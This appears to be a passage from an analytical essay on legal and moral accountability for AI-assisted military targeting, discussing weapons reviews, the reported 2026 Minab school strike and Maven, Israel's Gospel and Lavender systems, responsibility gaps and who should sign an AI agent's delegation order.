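Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits AI agents badly because an agent cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal, for instance because the commander knowingly took a serious risk of hitting civilians. The state must pay compensation for violations by its forces even if no one is convicted.

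### Which systems need a legal review

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. An interceptor clearly needs a review, but lawyers disagree about whether an agent that only proposes interceptors needs one.

On a broad reading, "method of warfare" includes how a force chooses its targets, so a system that nominates targets needs a review. On a narrow reading, software that informs people is no more a weapon than a map is. The broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since an unlawful pattern of attacks can begin with the nominations. But it needs a limit, because reviewing every AI agent would take too long. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for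 the Record* that one Pentagon platform alone had deployed over 60,000 agents. At one day per agent, a lawyer would need about 270 working years to review them.

Most of those agents probably do office work, so the department could review only those whose output informs decisions about attacks. That group should include agents that give legal advice. According to Stanley, some already provide real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, and a commander who follows a wrong answer may break the law in good faith.

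A review also goes out of date when the agent changes. Human Rights Watch warns that legal reviews lack adequate information when adoption outpaces testing. It would be sensible for the cell's legal review to expire whenever the test evidence behind it does.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Stanley said that within weeks the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had helped US forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". According to the same statement, the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. Stanley did not define either measure of time, so the figures do not show how long anyone spent checking a target.

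US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). That is one every 86 seconds on average, but it doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because many worked in parallel and had prepared beforehand.

One of the first day's targets was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Within a week of the strike, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali) reported that US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced an investigation under a general from outside Central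 Command and promised to share the truth (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026).

The Pentagon has not published the result of the investigation, but unnamed officials involved in it described the result to reporters, and the Los Angeles Times carried their account. Years earlier, analysts had correctly classified the site as a military compound. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows play markings on the ground. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification therefore went into Maven, and the site emerged as a recommended first-day target. Staff had previously taken hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

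In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Anzalone (2026) quotes the mission's phrase "beyond mere negligence" in *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com.

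The evidence for the main claims varies considerably.

| Claim | Who makes it | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Unnamed US officials and the UN mission | Well supported, but the US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| Outdated intelligence contributed | Unnamed US officials, and civil society groups that the mission cites | Well supported, but the Pentagon has published no finding |
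| Staff relied too much on the AI in Maven | Unnamed US officials | Alleged. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed US officials | Alleged. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory |
| The strike was a war crime | The UN mission, on "reasonable grounds" | Denied. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and State Department reject the findings |

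The officials' allegation about AI was only that some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, and they said it was unclear why. They did not say that AI had misidentified the school, and the wrong classification existed before anyone entered it into Maven. The UN findings quoted in the press concern the failure to verify the target and do not mention AI. On this evidence, excessive trust in software did not create the error but may have removed a chance to catch it.

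It is also uncertain whether slower work would have saved the school. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium alone would have left the old entry in the database, although staff with more time per target might have looked at a recent image. Hegseth's department had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and officials could not say whether a review by that team would have raised doubts. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and these have caught some anomalies, according to a Los Angeles Times source familiar with the work.

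The mission's legal finding rests on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also treated recklessness as sufficient for a war crime, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did, but the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court. The two accounts of the intelligence differ, though both could be true. The Straits Times says that, according to the mission, the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the American officials describe an old classification that nobody had corrected.

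The Pentagon's report could settle some of this. The officials called it nearly complete, but the department says the investigation is continuing. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections, and no release had been reported by early December. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, so the deadline would not start while the investigation remains open.

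### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military has used two systems in Gaza that became central to the debate about AI and targeting. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham said that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

In the best-known account of approval times, Abraham's report for +972 Magazine (2024), an officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing. Sources said that this check mainly confirmed that the target was a man. They also said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that the military knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong. If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people, though forces did not attack everyone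 on the list. In an earlier +972 report, a source said that staff had no time to examine the Gospel's targets in depth.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

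The statement describes what the rules require, while the officers described what people did. Both could be accurate, because people may not have followed the rule requiring an independent examination. The existence of the systems is confirmed, the 20-second approvals are alleged, and the IDF denies that Lavender identified targets. Logs showing how long each officer spent on each name and which sources they opened would settle much of the dispute, but the IDF has not published any. Human Rights Watch says it found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If that is right, spending longer on each name would have helped only when officers had better information to check it against.

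### Whether responsibility disappears

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). They argue that people are responsible only for what they can control or foresee. The developer cannot foresee what a learning system will do, the commander cannot control its choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.

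In the air-ambulance case, most of the responsibility is easy to assign. An engineer missed a copy of the false rule. The officer approved a launch while unsure, with six minutes left. The commander did not make civil flight plans a required source and left two officers to handle a queue that the cell could have predicted.

Nobody could have foreseen track 44 in particular, but the commander knew that the officers had missed 8 of 20 planted errors. A person who accepts a known risk can be responsible for the result even if they didn't predict the exact case. The gap argument is stronger when a fault is new and no reasonable test would have revealed it. In that case there may be nobody to blame, as with some mechanical failures, though the state may still owe the victims something.

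Responsibility can also be divided among so many people that the practical result is much the same. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had picked the wrong building and targeting databases did not show the embassy's current address. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor found that the aircrew bore no responsibility for receiving a wrong target, and thought it inappropriate to charge senior leaders because another agency had misinformed them. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. No AI was involved. The officials who described the Minab investigation similarly spoke of many small decisions, and outdated data was a problem in both cases. AI can add people and steps to such a chain, but armed forces could lose track of responsibility without it.

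### Whether the nearest operator takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest human absorbs the blame, even if that person had little real control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 partly supports this. A self-driving Uber test car hit her while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber supervised its drivers poorly and had not designed its software to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The driver was at fault and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but she was the only one convicted.

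In the Belgrade case, by contrast, the aircrew who dropped the bombs escaped blame. Perhaps blame tends to fall on whoever made the most visible single mistake, whether or not they were the last to act. Two cases cannot establish this, but the possibility is a reason to design the record carefully. The cell's log records the time of the officer's approval to the second. If it did not also record the queue, the officer would be easier to blame and the commander's staffing decision would be harder to see.

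Contracts can also shift blame. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data in Maven. People familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often understand their tools differently from how the contract describes them. Staff who thought Maven was checking for stale information may therefore have been responsible for that check without knowing it.

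### Who should sign the delegation order

Militaries traditionally hold the commander who authorises the use of a system responsible for the risk. This is practical because the commander can change the limits, add staff or withdraw the agent, whereas an officer at the console can do little more than reject one proposal at a time. A commander who expects to answer for the result also has a reason to read the test report before authorising the system.

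The objection to blaming the cell's commander is that the commander may have had no real choice. If a higher headquarters imposes the agent, fixes the staff at two and demands 60 decisions an hour, holding the commander responsible only shifts the blame up one rank, to another person who had little control over what happened.

These views lead to different rules about who should sign for an agent's risk. If using an agent can leave no one responsible, someone has to accept the known error rate in writing before the agent starts work, and an agent whose risk nobody will accept should not have the task. If blame falls on the nearest operator, the officer who approves the agent's actions should not be the one who signs, and the order should state how much time and information that officer will have. If the commander owns the risk, the commander should sign, but only with the power to refuse.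 If a superior has removed that power, the superior should sign too.

Engineers and suppliers can sign statements of fact, such as which version they tested and which faults they know about. They should be answerable if those statements are false or careless, but they cannot accept a military risk on the commander's behalf.

The cell's commander might therefore add a seventh paragraph to the standing order:

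"7. Responsibility. I authorise this use and can withdraw it at any time. In the last test, officers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, and I accept the risk this implies. The agent does not check whether stored intelligence is out of date. It must query civil flight plans before proposing any launch. An officer who is unsure may refuse a launch, and I will answer for the delay. The cell commander signed this statement, and the base commander, who set the staff at two officers, countersigned it."
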